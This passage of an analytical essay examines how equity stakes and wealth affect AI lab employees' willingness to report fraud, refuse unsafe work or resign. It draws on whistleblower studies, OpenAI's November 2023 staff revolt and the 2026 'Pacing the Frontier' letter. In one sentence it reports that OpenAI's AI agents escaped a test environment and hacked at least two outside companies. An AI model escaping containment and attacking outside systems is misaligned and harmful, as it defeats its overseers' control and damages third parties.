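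People with valuable options about to vest were the most willing to report, with an average of 6.04, though they should have been the least willing if people simply avoided losing money. People whose options were worthless and years from vesting were next, at 5.80. The other two groups averaged about 5.4 and 5.5, judging from the combined figures. The largest gap between groups is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

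Scheetz and colleagues propose that people with something immediate to lose want to stop the fraud before it does more damage. This would match the case above in which a later fall is larger than an early one. But they also found a less admirable explanation, which is that someone who plans to sell first has little to lose by reporting. Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud, and when asked, 85% of participants said they knew this was insider trading.

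Scheetz and colleagues also compared the option holders, who averaged 5.69, with a control group of 216 salaried employees, who averaged 5.85. The difference was not statistically significant, which they take as support for Sloan's doubts. The test is weak because 57% of the control group had held stock options at some point.

Both experiments measured what people said they would do. The average answer in the options study was well above the middle of the scale, yet whistleblowers emerged at only about a tenth of the companies that Call and colleagues studied. Many employees at those companies will have known nothing of the misreporting, but people are also probably more willing to report in a survey than at work. An anonymous internal report may also never reach investors, so it need not lower the share price and cost the employee money.

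### Cash awards as a counterweight

An award for whistleblowing could offset the loss on an employee's shares. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By the time Berger and Lee described the programme, it had paid more than $1.3 billion in 328 awards, or about $4 million each. The programme began only in August 2011, so employees at the firms in Call and colleagues' sample mostly had no such award to weigh against their stock options.

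The median Anthropic employee would need the SEC to collect between $3.3 million and $10 million to recover a $1 million loss on their shares. An employee with $100 million in shares would need ten times as much. Those are plausible penalties for a serious fraud at a very large company. But the employee takes the loss as soon as the price falls, while an award may come years later or never.

Awards appear to influence behaviour. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo's *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2017) found in a laboratory experiment that financial rewards made whistleblowing significantly more likely and did little to displace people's other motives. Barros's *Examining incentive contracts for whistleblowing intentions* (2024) reviewed 35 papers on whistleblowing incentives, and most of those that tested money found that it increased people's willingness to report. Companies seem to respond as well.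 According to Chicago Booth's summary, Berger and Lee found that a standard measure of fraud risk fell by up to 22% after the SEC programme began, among companies not previously affected by state whistleblower laws.

But an award may discourage employees from reporting if they consider it too small, according to an experiment by Taylor and Guthrie described in Carrier Management (2015). The offer seemed to turn a moral decision into a financial one. If so, a $50,000 award might deter more reports than it prompts among people with $10 million in shares.

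An award that grows with the penalty also gives people a reason to delay reporting. *Study says financial awards can actually discourage whistleblowers from reporting fraud* (2017) quotes Wainberg, one of the researchers, as warning that people may wait for a fraud to grow first. Delay would be especially dangerous if the problem were a flaw in a model customers were already using.

Very large whistleblower awards may also leave employees with less to report. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which a manager discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw, and decides whether to tell a worker who could either fix it or report it. The manager shares the information when awards are moderate but withholds it when they are very large, and the defect may then go unrepaired. This would be a serious problem for a frontier lab,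 which depends on its researchers to find and fix such defects.

An award also doesn't compensate the colleagues who lose money, and it may make them angrier at the whistleblower for profiting from their loss. The SEC would not pay an award for a warning about a dangerous but lawful release, because there would be no securities violation and no penalty to share.

### When a safety objection lowers the price

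Accounting fraud is a special case because the false figures inflate the share price, so exposing them almost always lowers it. A safety objection does not affect the price in such a consistent way.

A refusal that delays an important product can cost employees who hold stock about as much as exposing a fraud would. Investors value the labs mainly for their expected future earnings, so evidence that a lab's next model is unsafe could reduce the company's value by more than the revenue lost in a few months' delay.

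Other objections barely affect the price. If one engineer declines a task and a colleague takes it over, investors will probably never hear of it, so any deterrent must come from the risk of dismissal. Even public criticism may have little effect. Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and others criticised OpenAI's approach to safety in the spring of 2024, but investors' valuation of the company rose by more than 80% between that February and October. The criticism may have slowed the rise, but any loss was small compared with the gain.

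Going public could change this even if investors remain unconcerned about safety. A private company's valuation usually changes only when it raises money or arranges a share sale, so it is hard to connect a change to one person's interview. After a listing, employees can watch the share price move within minutes of a disclosure, and they may blame the colleague who made it even when the timing is a coincidence.

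An employee's objection can also protect the share price. Suppose a release has a 5% chance of causing an accident that would halve the company's value, and delaying it to fix the problem would cost 1% of that value. The risk of an accident costs shareholders 2.5% on average, so an employee with $10 million in shares would gain $150,000 on average from the delay, and their equity gives them a reason to object.

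But leaders hold shares too, usually far more of them, and have the same reason to accept an objection that protects the company's value. The remaining disputes will more often be ones where leaders expect caution to lower the share price. They may be wrong, particularly if their own stakes have biased their view of the risk. An employee who sees the danger more clearly could then still protect everyone's shares by refusing.

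The share price also doesn't reflect most of the harm a company could do to other people. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so an accident that did $3 trillion of damage would cost Anthropic's shareholders at most $1.5 trillion, the company's value when it listed. An employee who thought only about the share price would therefore accept some risks that the public would not.

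## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

An equity stake discourages employees from refusing when refusal would lower the share price, but encourages them to refuse when leadership's decision threatens the price, as it did when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days.

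### From the dismissal to Altman's return

The four directors who decided to fire Sam Altman were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. GeekWire reconstructed the events from filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On the evening of Thursday, November 16, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. At noon on Friday they told Altman he was fired, and immediately published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board.

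Brockman, research head Jakub Pachocki and a handful of others resigned within hours. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced he was ready to hire Altman and members of his team.

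In a letter on Monday, staff wrote that the directors "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", and called on all of them to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, the signatories wrote, they "may choose to" leave for Microsoft, which did not commit any of them to going. According to PYMNTS, they also said Microsoft had promised them all jobs.

The number of signatories rose quickly during the day. *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* (FOX Business) reported more than 500, about 65% of the staff. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported nearly 600. By early evening in New York the total had passed 700, or 91%, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had helped dismiss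 Altman three days earlier.

On Tuesday Altman agreed on a new board with Microsoft's executives and the remaining directors, and OpenAI announced his return that night. The signatories did not get everything they had asked for, since D'Angelo kept his seat, but none of them had to carry out their threat.

### The share sale and the value of staff equity

When the board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's employees were weeks away from a tender offer. A group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of their stock, and possibly more, at a company valuation of $86 billion. That was about three times the $29 billion valuation used in share sales earlier that year.

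By Saturday the sale was in doubt. Three former employees who had planned to take part told The Information that they expected no sale, or one at a lower price. That night the outlet updated its report to say that the sale appeared safe again because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. Anyone following the news could see that the sale depended largely on whether Altman returned. After he did, The Information reported that the sale was back on track. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023) adds that OpenAI gave sellers an extra month to decide.

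The sale covered only a small part of employees' equity. On the Monday of the letter, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella that paying the staff for their equity would cost an estimated $25 billion without Sutskever's holding, or $29 billion with his vested units. Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*, therefore puts Sutskever's vested equity at about $4 billion.

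Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, compares Lightcap's higher total with the older $29 billion valuation of the whole company. The match is probably a coincidence, because at that valuation Sutskever would have had nearly 14% of OpenAI and there would have been nothing left for Microsoft or the other investors. At $86 billion, Sutskever would have had under 5% and the staff as a whole about a third, which is easier to believe.

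On that reading, a lower price threatened employees far more than a cancelled sale did. If OpenAI's valuation had fallen back to $29 billion, holdings worth $25 billion would have lost nearly $17 billion. Investors feared a steeper fall. *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* (Beltran, 2023) reports that OpenAI might have become worthless with Altman at Microsoft, and that some venture capital firms were considering suing the board.

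Split evenly among 770 people, $25 billion is about $32 million each, but a few early employees must have held much of it. Best of AI, summarising a report by Business Insider, describes a more ordinary package of $2 million in equity over four years, plus a base salary that typically started at $300,000. Equity worth $2 million at the $29 billion valuation would have been worth nearly $6 million at $86 billion. An employee with that grant would have lost about $4 million if the valuation had fallen back to $29 billion, though much of the grant would not yet have vested.

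### What Microsoft offered to replace

Nadella testified at the trial in 2026 that matching what OpenAI's employees already had would have cost Microsoft nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Accounts differ on what the money would have covered. GeekWire says it would have matched employees' pay and unvested equity, while Lightcap's texts discuss paying people for their equity, apparently including what had vested. The difference would have mattered a great deal to long-serving staff, because if Microsoft had replaced only their unvested equity, they would have been left with vested units in a company whose staff had gone.

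Most signatories could not have known Microsoft's terms. They signed on Monday, after Microsoft had promised them jobs, but Scott did not publicly offer to match their pay until Tuesday. Best of AI describes an earlier verbal promise that some employees doubted Microsoft would keep. They had reason to doubt it, because Microsoft's own staff had been through layoffs and a salary freeze and were angry that newcomers might get far better terms.

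Employees had other reasons not to want to join Microsoft. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports, again citing Business Insider, that they thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving. According to Wccftech, a former employee called the threat to leave a bluff.

A threat to quit can work even as a bluff if the other side finds it too risky to test. Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat more credible, and the directors had to consider what would happen if only half of the signatories left. Nadella testified that he, too, worried about employees leaving en masse, according to Courthouse News.

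OpenAI's secret exit terms were still in force. A threat to cancel vested units can frighten someone who leaves alone, but it would have been nearly useless against 700 people at once, because the board needed them to stay and the units would have been worth little if they had left.

### Why employees signed

Fortune's newsletter (2023) was writing about the conflict between OpenAI's nonprofit structure and its need to fund enormous costs when it concluded, the day after Altman's return, that it "looks like the money won." The remark is therefore not evidence of what the signatories wanted. The better evidence that money motivated them is circumstantial. Nearly everyone with equity stood to lose from the dismissal, the press was openly linking the sale to Altman's return, and employees later mentioned the losses they would have faced at Microsoft. Their reluctance to move there fits this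 explanation well, because OpenAI with Altman in charge would have made them richest.

Loyalty to Altman probably mattered early on. Scott's "horde" seems to have come forward within a day or two, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before there was a majority to join. Scott's information presumably came from Altman's side, so he may have exaggerated the numbers. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, told Big Think that many Silicon Valley companies cultivate a sense of mission but OpenAI "took it to a different level." In such a company, people may have seen Altman's leadership and the mission as inseparable. Altman held no direct equity, so if his supporters were acting for money, they were acting for their own.

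There is good evidence that people were angry about the lack of explanation. The signatories complained that the directors had given no evidence for their allegations. Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he could not get clear answers either, and called the situation "amateur city". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, concludes that the board failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go.

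The trial showed that the directors did have reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Sutskever had written them a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern that included resistance to the board's oversight. A pattern is harder to explain in a short statement than a single scandal, but the directors could have told the staff far more than they did. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, which may be why nobody had prepared a fuller explanation.

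Sutskever's testimony is also the best evidence for fear of collapse as a motive for signing. He had wanted Altman gone, but he signed the letter and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Asked under oath in October 2025 whether he had worried about losing his equity that weekend, he said he had not. People are not always reliable about their own motives, particularly two years later, and saving OpenAI also protected his $4 billion in equity. But he had accepted a large financial risk by voting to dismiss Altman, so his answer deserves some weight.

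Other employees had at least as much reason to be afraid. By Sutskever's account, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. An employee with no equity who heard about that exchange might still have signed the letter to protect a job, a research project or the mission as they understood it.

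This kind of fear reinforces itself, because each person who leaves makes the company less valuable to those who remain and so gives them more reason to leave. The many bankers who left after the Archegos collapse were in much the same position. A public list of people threatening to resign could have this effect before anyone left.

Some people also signed because others had. Best of AI reports that many felt pressured. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who refused to sign, has also described pressure to do so. He agreed that the directors should resign, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace them. OpenAI dismissed him the following year, and he says it first questioned him about his team's loyalty and what he had done during the crisis.

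Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI #8* that if people who did not sign later suffered for it, a 95% signature rate is weak evidence of how many believed what they had signed. This is a fair warning about the final total, although it relies heavily on Aschenbrenner's account. Conformity explains the last 200 names better than the first 500, because the first signatories had no majority to follow and it was not obvious on Monday morning that Altman would win.

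Loyalty and anger probably started the revolt. Fear for the company, including its share price, probably then spread it to people who had no strong feelings about Altman, and social pressure probably helped make it nearly unanimous. Money probably mattered, since so much of it was at stake, but nobody has shown that the letter would have failed without the financial motive.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

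The explanations make different predictions about who signed early and what would have kept people from signing:

| Explanation | Likely early signatories | What would have reduced the count |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Staff with the most equity, especially equity they could soon sell | A guaranteed sale at $86 billion under a new chief executive |
| Loyalty to Altman | Staff who had worked closely with him | Altman asking them not to sign |
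| Anger at an unexplained decision | Staff who knew least about the board's reasons | Publication of the board's evidence |
| Fear of collapse | Staff whose teams were already losing people | A credible plan to keep the company running |
| Conformity | None, since it mainly explains late signatures | A secret ballot |

The most useful record would show when each person signed and how much vested and unvested equity they held. It would still be hard to interpret, because long-serving employees tended to have both more equity and closer ties to Altman. If the 2023 sale had a minimum holding period, as OpenAI's later sales did, a researcher could compare employees who received their first equity just before the cut-off with those who received it just after. Only the first group would have been eligible to sell, but both should have been about equally loyal to Altman. If the first group signed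 noticeably sooner or at a higher rate, the sale probably influenced their decision.

Private messages from that weekend would help too, particularly those between junior employees, who had less reason to expect that anyone else would read them. The Musk case, which concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, produced few of these. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026. GeekWire notes that the exhibits it read were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. They reveal a good deal about what executives thought but very little about the hundreds of people below them.

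### When the share price favours refusal

Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign, even though they had large equity stakes, most of which they could not sell at the time. Equity therefore does not prevent collective refusal. In this case, it gave staff a reason to refuse, because the board decision they were resisting threatened the value of their shares.

It is less clear how strong that reason was for any one person. Suppose one more signature raised the chance of Altman's return by a tenth of a percentage point. For an employee who stood to lose $4 million, signing would then have been worth $4,000, which is not much to someone with that kind of wealth. But signing carried almost no risk. The letter did not commit anyone to resign, and once a few hundred people had signed, the board could hardly have dismissed them.

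Suppose an employee with $6 million in equity considers signing a similar letter threatening resignations unless the company withholds a profitable but dangerous model. If withholding it would lower the share price by 10%, success would cost the employee $600,000. If one signature raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, signing costs the employee an expected $600 through the lower share price, which alone would deter hardly anyone.

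The larger difference is in how other people would behave. In 2023 senior executives signed the letter, investors pushed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to all the staff. All of them had money or influence to protect by bringing him back. Executives and investors would probably oppose a letter that threatened to lower the share price, and colleagues might press people not to sign. Few competitors would want to match the pay of hundreds of researchers who had just refused to release a model. The early signatories would then face a real risk of dismissal. If half of the employee's $6 million were unvested, even a 5% chance of dismissal would mean an expected loss of $150,000, or 250 times the expected loss from the share price.

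The November letter is therefore good evidence that a lab's staff can organise within days and that a board may be unable to resist them, but much weaker evidence that staff would organise like this over safety. Employees of several labs signed a letter in July 2026 on pacing AI development, but they were asking a government to act rather than threatening to resign.

The episode also complicates the case for treating employees as a check on leadership. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to put the mission ahead of investors' returns, and the staff made its decision to dismiss Altman impossible to sustain. People still dispute whether the directors had good grounds for the dismissal, and whether the staff were right depends on the answer. But any board that is meant to ignore the share price will face the same difficulty when employees own a large part of the company. For example, if the directors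 elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust halted a major release, they would impose a loss on nearly all of the company's staff.

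## When wealth makes refusal easier

As employees sell their shares, they have less reason to protect the share price and depend less on the company. Paying researchers in equity may therefore eventually make them freer to refuse, because someone who can afford to retire has little reason to fear dismissal.

### How much independence a sale buys

A hypothetical researcher has $300,000 in savings and would forfeit $5 million of unvested equity by leaving. A colleague would forfeit the same amount but has already sold shares and has $20 million in the bank. Leaving would cost the researcher 94% of their combined savings and equity, but the colleague only 20%. If each halving of wealth hurts equally, a 5% risk of dismissal is as bad for the researcher as a certain loss of 13% of their savings and equity. For the colleague, it is as bad as losing about 1%. The colleague would need about $333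 million in unvested equity for leaving to hurt as much as it would hurt the researcher.

The deterrent effect of unvested equity depends on how large it is compared with the employee's other wealth. A rising share price doesn't weaken that effect unless the employee sells vested shares, because it increases the value of vested and unvested shares together.

Once Anthropic has published its results for 2026, its staff will have been able to sell no more than 45% of their stock, and only if that much has vested. Someone with $10 million in stock, probably close to the median, could have sold $4.5 million of it and kept $2.25 million if half went in tax. A common rule of thumb in financial planning is that people can spend about 4% of their savings each year without running out, so this person could spend $90,000 a year. On the same assumptions, someone with the average $44 million could spend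 nearly $400,000 a year.

Employees can also commit the money that would make them independent before they receive it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth*, relays a New York Times report that some staff began buying homes months before the listing, using their expected shares as financial backing. The median house in San Francisco cost $2.39 million in October, slightly more than the median employee would have after tax. An employee who buys such a house with a large mortgage may still need the salary despite being rich on paper.

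### Being able to leave and wanting to object

Money removes an obstacle to refusing, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to refuse. An employee who agrees with leadership may use that financial freedom to work less or start a company.

At Anthropic, the people most inclined to object may also be among the richest. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community and that many were involved in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Early employees tend to hold the oldest and cheapest options, which are the most likely to have vested. Recent recruits have less money to fall back on, and some probably joined for reasons other than safety. Former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown.

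If the early employees use their wealth to leave, Anthropic will lose many of the people best placed to refuse. A former employee can speak more freely but cannot decline to sign off on a test, and will not hear about later tests. Financial independence is more useful inside the lab, where someone who doesn't fear dismissal can refuse a task, explain why, and let the company decide what to do.

### Lottery winners and work

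Lotteries give economists a good way to measure how wealth affects work, because luck decides who wins. Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote surveyed winners in Massachusetts whose prizes came in yearly instalments. In *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (2001), they found that winners earned about 11 cents less from work for each extra dollar of yearly prize money.

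Later estimates differ in size. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (2024), Mikhail Golosov and colleagues used American tax records and found a much larger response, with an extra dollar of unearned income reducing a household's earnings by about 50 cents.

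An Anthropic employee who sells $10 million of shares and keeps $5 million after tax could spend $200,000 a year under the 4% rule. The Swedish estimate implies that this person would earn about $50,000 less from work each year, and Golosov's estimate implies about $100,000 less. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers at Anthropic, so the reduction would be between an eighth and a third of base salary. This is a rough extrapolation, since most lottery prizes are far smaller. The estimates are also averages, so they don't show whether everyone works a little less or a few people quit.

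Richard Arvey, Itzhak Harpaz and Hui Liao surveyed 117 lottery winners for *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* (2004) and found that about 85% had kept working. Winners were more likely to continue if work was central to their lives, as it presumably is for many AI researchers. None of this research measured whether winners became more willing to argue with their managers, which matters more here than how many hours they worked.

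### Departures after a stock market listing

Shai Bernstein's research on inventors comes closer to the situation at the labs. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011) compares companies that went public with companies that filed to do so in the same year but withdrew. Simply comparing companies before and after they list would be misleading, because they often list just after a breakthrough, when their research might have slowed anyway. Since weaker companies might be more likely to withdraw, Bernstein also used movements of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing. A fall in the index made companies more likely to cancel but should have had little other effect on their later research.

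Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, summarises a later version of the study that covered nearly 2,000 companies and 40,000 patents. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave if their company went public. Among those who stayed, patent quality, measured by citations from later patents, fell by 48%.

Bernstein found more support for managers' caution than for new wealth as the reason inventors leave newly listed companies. Managers of a listed company may choose safer projects because they worry about investors' reactions, and ambitious inventors may then leave. Fewer inventors left where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from investors. If wealth were the whole explanation, that should have made little difference, because inventors can sell their shares after the listing either way. Bernstein could not rule out that weaker incentives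 for inventors also mattered. Anthropic's founders control a majority of the general votes, which should shield its managers from the same pressure and keep some researchers from leaving.

Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie (2020), in *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation*, applied a similar method to American census data on whole workforces. Within three years of the IPO filing, an average of 2.3% of employees had left to take one of the five top positions at a startup. Completing the IPO raised that rate by 5.3 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among younger and better-paid staff, and was larger at high-tech firms. Completing the IPO did not change the rate of departures to established companies.

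This pattern fits the idea that wealth makes people more independent, because someone with savings can accept a startup's low pay and high risk but needs no savings to join an established company. Babina and colleagues prefer an explanation much like Bernstein's, in which listed companies become less willing to experiment. Their estimates apply to firms whose listing depended on market conditions, and Anthropic's probably did not. The estimates are also weak evidence about protest, since leaving to run a startup is usually a career move.

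### Anthropic after its listing

Palazzolo raised the question on the morning of the listing, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* No exodus had become public by early December, but two weeks is far too short to tell. Most of the staff's stock is still locked up, and Babina and colleagues counted departures over three years. The spring of 2027 will be a better test, because employees can sell much more of their stock then.

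Even then, it will be hard to tell why people leave. A developer known as Thariq left Anthropic in October after more than a year on its coding tool. He praised the mission and said he trusted his colleagues to lead it, according to EconoTimes' *Thariq Says He Left Anthropic After More Than a Year* (2026). A less friendly departure might look the same from outside if the person preferred not to quarrel in public. OpenAI said in July that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave that month, according to Chang's *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (2026). The title alone doesn't show whether the executive left in protest, from exhaustion or for a better job.

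### Resignations and public criticism in 2025 and 2026

Some people who left AI labs have given their reasons. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and that the pace of AI development terrified him. He later cofounded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril.

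Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September attracted far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Stanciuc (2026) sets out his argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon considered the labs' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure on them, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such technology. He argued that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

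Coxon's case gives some support to the argument that financial independence makes refusal easier, since he still had OpenAI equity when he gave up his Anthropic equity. But Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers even though he expected refusing to cost his family most of its wealth. Strong conviction can evidently substitute for financial security, though probably in few people.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day, but he stayed at the company and had not refused any work. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make AI that is far more capable than people behave as intended. It was remarkable for a senior employee to write this two months before a listing, though it was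 less risky at Anthropic than it would have been elsewhere, because the company had itself warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The two men now have different kinds of influence. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within days, according to Mills, and on the day of the listing he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. Hubinger reached fewer people but still directs research inside the company. Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about the future. If that worry is justified, refusals by employees may matter more later, when he can no longer refuse as one of them.

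Employees have challenged their employers more directly over military work. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected terms sought by the US Department of War, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept them. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories argued that officials were trying to divide the companies, and that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

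The signatories were asking their leaders to turn down a customer, which is closer to refusal than a general warning about AI. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned over it in March. Most of the signatories evidently stayed, even though Google and OpenAI pay well and many of them could probably have afforded to leave.

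### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, is the largest public statement by lab employees so far. It says the labs believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. It argues that society might then need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

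They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so an employee could sign while believing that a slowdown would be a mistake today or might never be necessary.

The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An early version of the letter's website listed 1,171 signatories. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gave a higher figure the day after publication, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 by August 2.

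Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reproduces a breakdown that Andrew Trask compiled on the first evening:

| Employer | Signatories | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask searched the letter's website for each company's name and took staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the shares are approximate. The OpenAI figure is probably too low, because the company's headcount in March and its hiring plans suggest it had around 6,000 employees in July. If so, nearly 6% of its staff had signed.

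Anthropic's employees signed the letter at the highest rate. They are probably among the richest, but their wealth shouldn't get the credit, because Anthropic has recruited people who worry about AI since it was founded. Employees who signed were also agreeing with their CEO, Dario Amodei, who signed along with his fellow cofounders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah.

Signing seems to have carried little risk at OpenAI too. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, both signed, and the company endorsed the letter. Within two days Axios reported Sam Altman's podcast remark that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". *AI leaders beg* (2026), a later Axios article, reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with backing from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Employees who signed in July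 could not have known about September, and the first to sign may not have known that their leaders would endorse the letter. But nobody who signed later that week had much reason to fear for their job.

Their shares were not at much risk either. A coordinated slowdown might reduce the labs' profits, but the letter asked only for preparations, and one more signature barely changed the chance of a slowdown. Less than four months later, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

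Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was missing from the list of employers. In July, its staff may have feared how their leadership would react, or they may have disagreed with the letter. No one knows how many of them wanted to sign, which limits what can be inferred from their silence.

Signers risked little, partly because the letter was carefully worded. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz agreed in part but thought that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. Both are probably right, so the letter is limited evidence about refusal. Fewer employees would sign a promise to stop working on automated AI research unless certain safeguards were in place, but their responses would show much more about how equity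 affects them.

The letter is better evidence of what employees believe. More than a thousand people with a financial interest in rapid progress publicly supported preparing to slow it, so they still had concerns despite owning shares. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge". An employee who later considers refusing a task will know that hundreds of colleagues share the concern, which makes a collective refusal easier to organise.

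### Hiring people who care less about money

A lab could also try to recruit people whom equity does not influence much. Fore relays an Axios report that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Amodei has reportedly worried that such large financial incentives make it harder to keep employees committed to the mission.

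One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, "I was honest and said no, I would not be happy". The question may put honest candidates at a disadvantage. Some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching for these interviews, according to Fore, and a coach can easily supply a better answer. A choice between more equity and more salary would be harder to fake, because candidates would have to give up some of one to get more of the other. But some people may prefer salary only because they dislike risk.

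The question describes a sacrifice that the company has already chosen, so an honest answer helps identify people who would accept a cautious decision by their leaders. Such people might not have joined a revolt like OpenAI's in November 2023, and that restraint would be valuable if the board ever halted a release. But a candidate could pass by being loyal, and a loyal employee may also go along when leaders decide to take a risk.

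### Pledges to give equity away

Anthropic's seven cofounders have promised to donate 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Each would still keep about $4 billion. Many employees also plan to give, and the company matches some of their gifts with its own shares. Kanchwala reports that Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on animal welfare, has received gifts of about $100,000 and $50,000 from employees and is discussing others worth millions.

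Giving shares away should weaken the financial incentive to comply if the employee cares mainly about personal wealth. If the share price fell by 10%, someone with $10 million in stock who had pledged half of it would lose $500,000 of their own money instead of $1 million, and the charity would lose the other $500,000.

But people who make large pledges usually care a good deal about the charity. Let *S* be the value of the stake, *g* the fraction pledged, *d* the fall in the share price, and *w* how much the donor values a dollar given to charity compared with a dollar kept. The loss, as the donor sees it, is

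*S* × *d* × (1 − *g* + *w* × *g*)

Pledging half the stake halves the loss if *w* is zero, makes no difference if *w* is one, and increases the loss if *w* is greater than one. The last case is quite plausible among the very rich, because another million would change little in their own lives but could pay for a lot of medicine abroad. The charity evaluator GiveWell has often estimated that its best programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. A donor who accepts that figure could see a $500,000 loss to charity as 100 deaths, and might think it selfish to blow the whistle.

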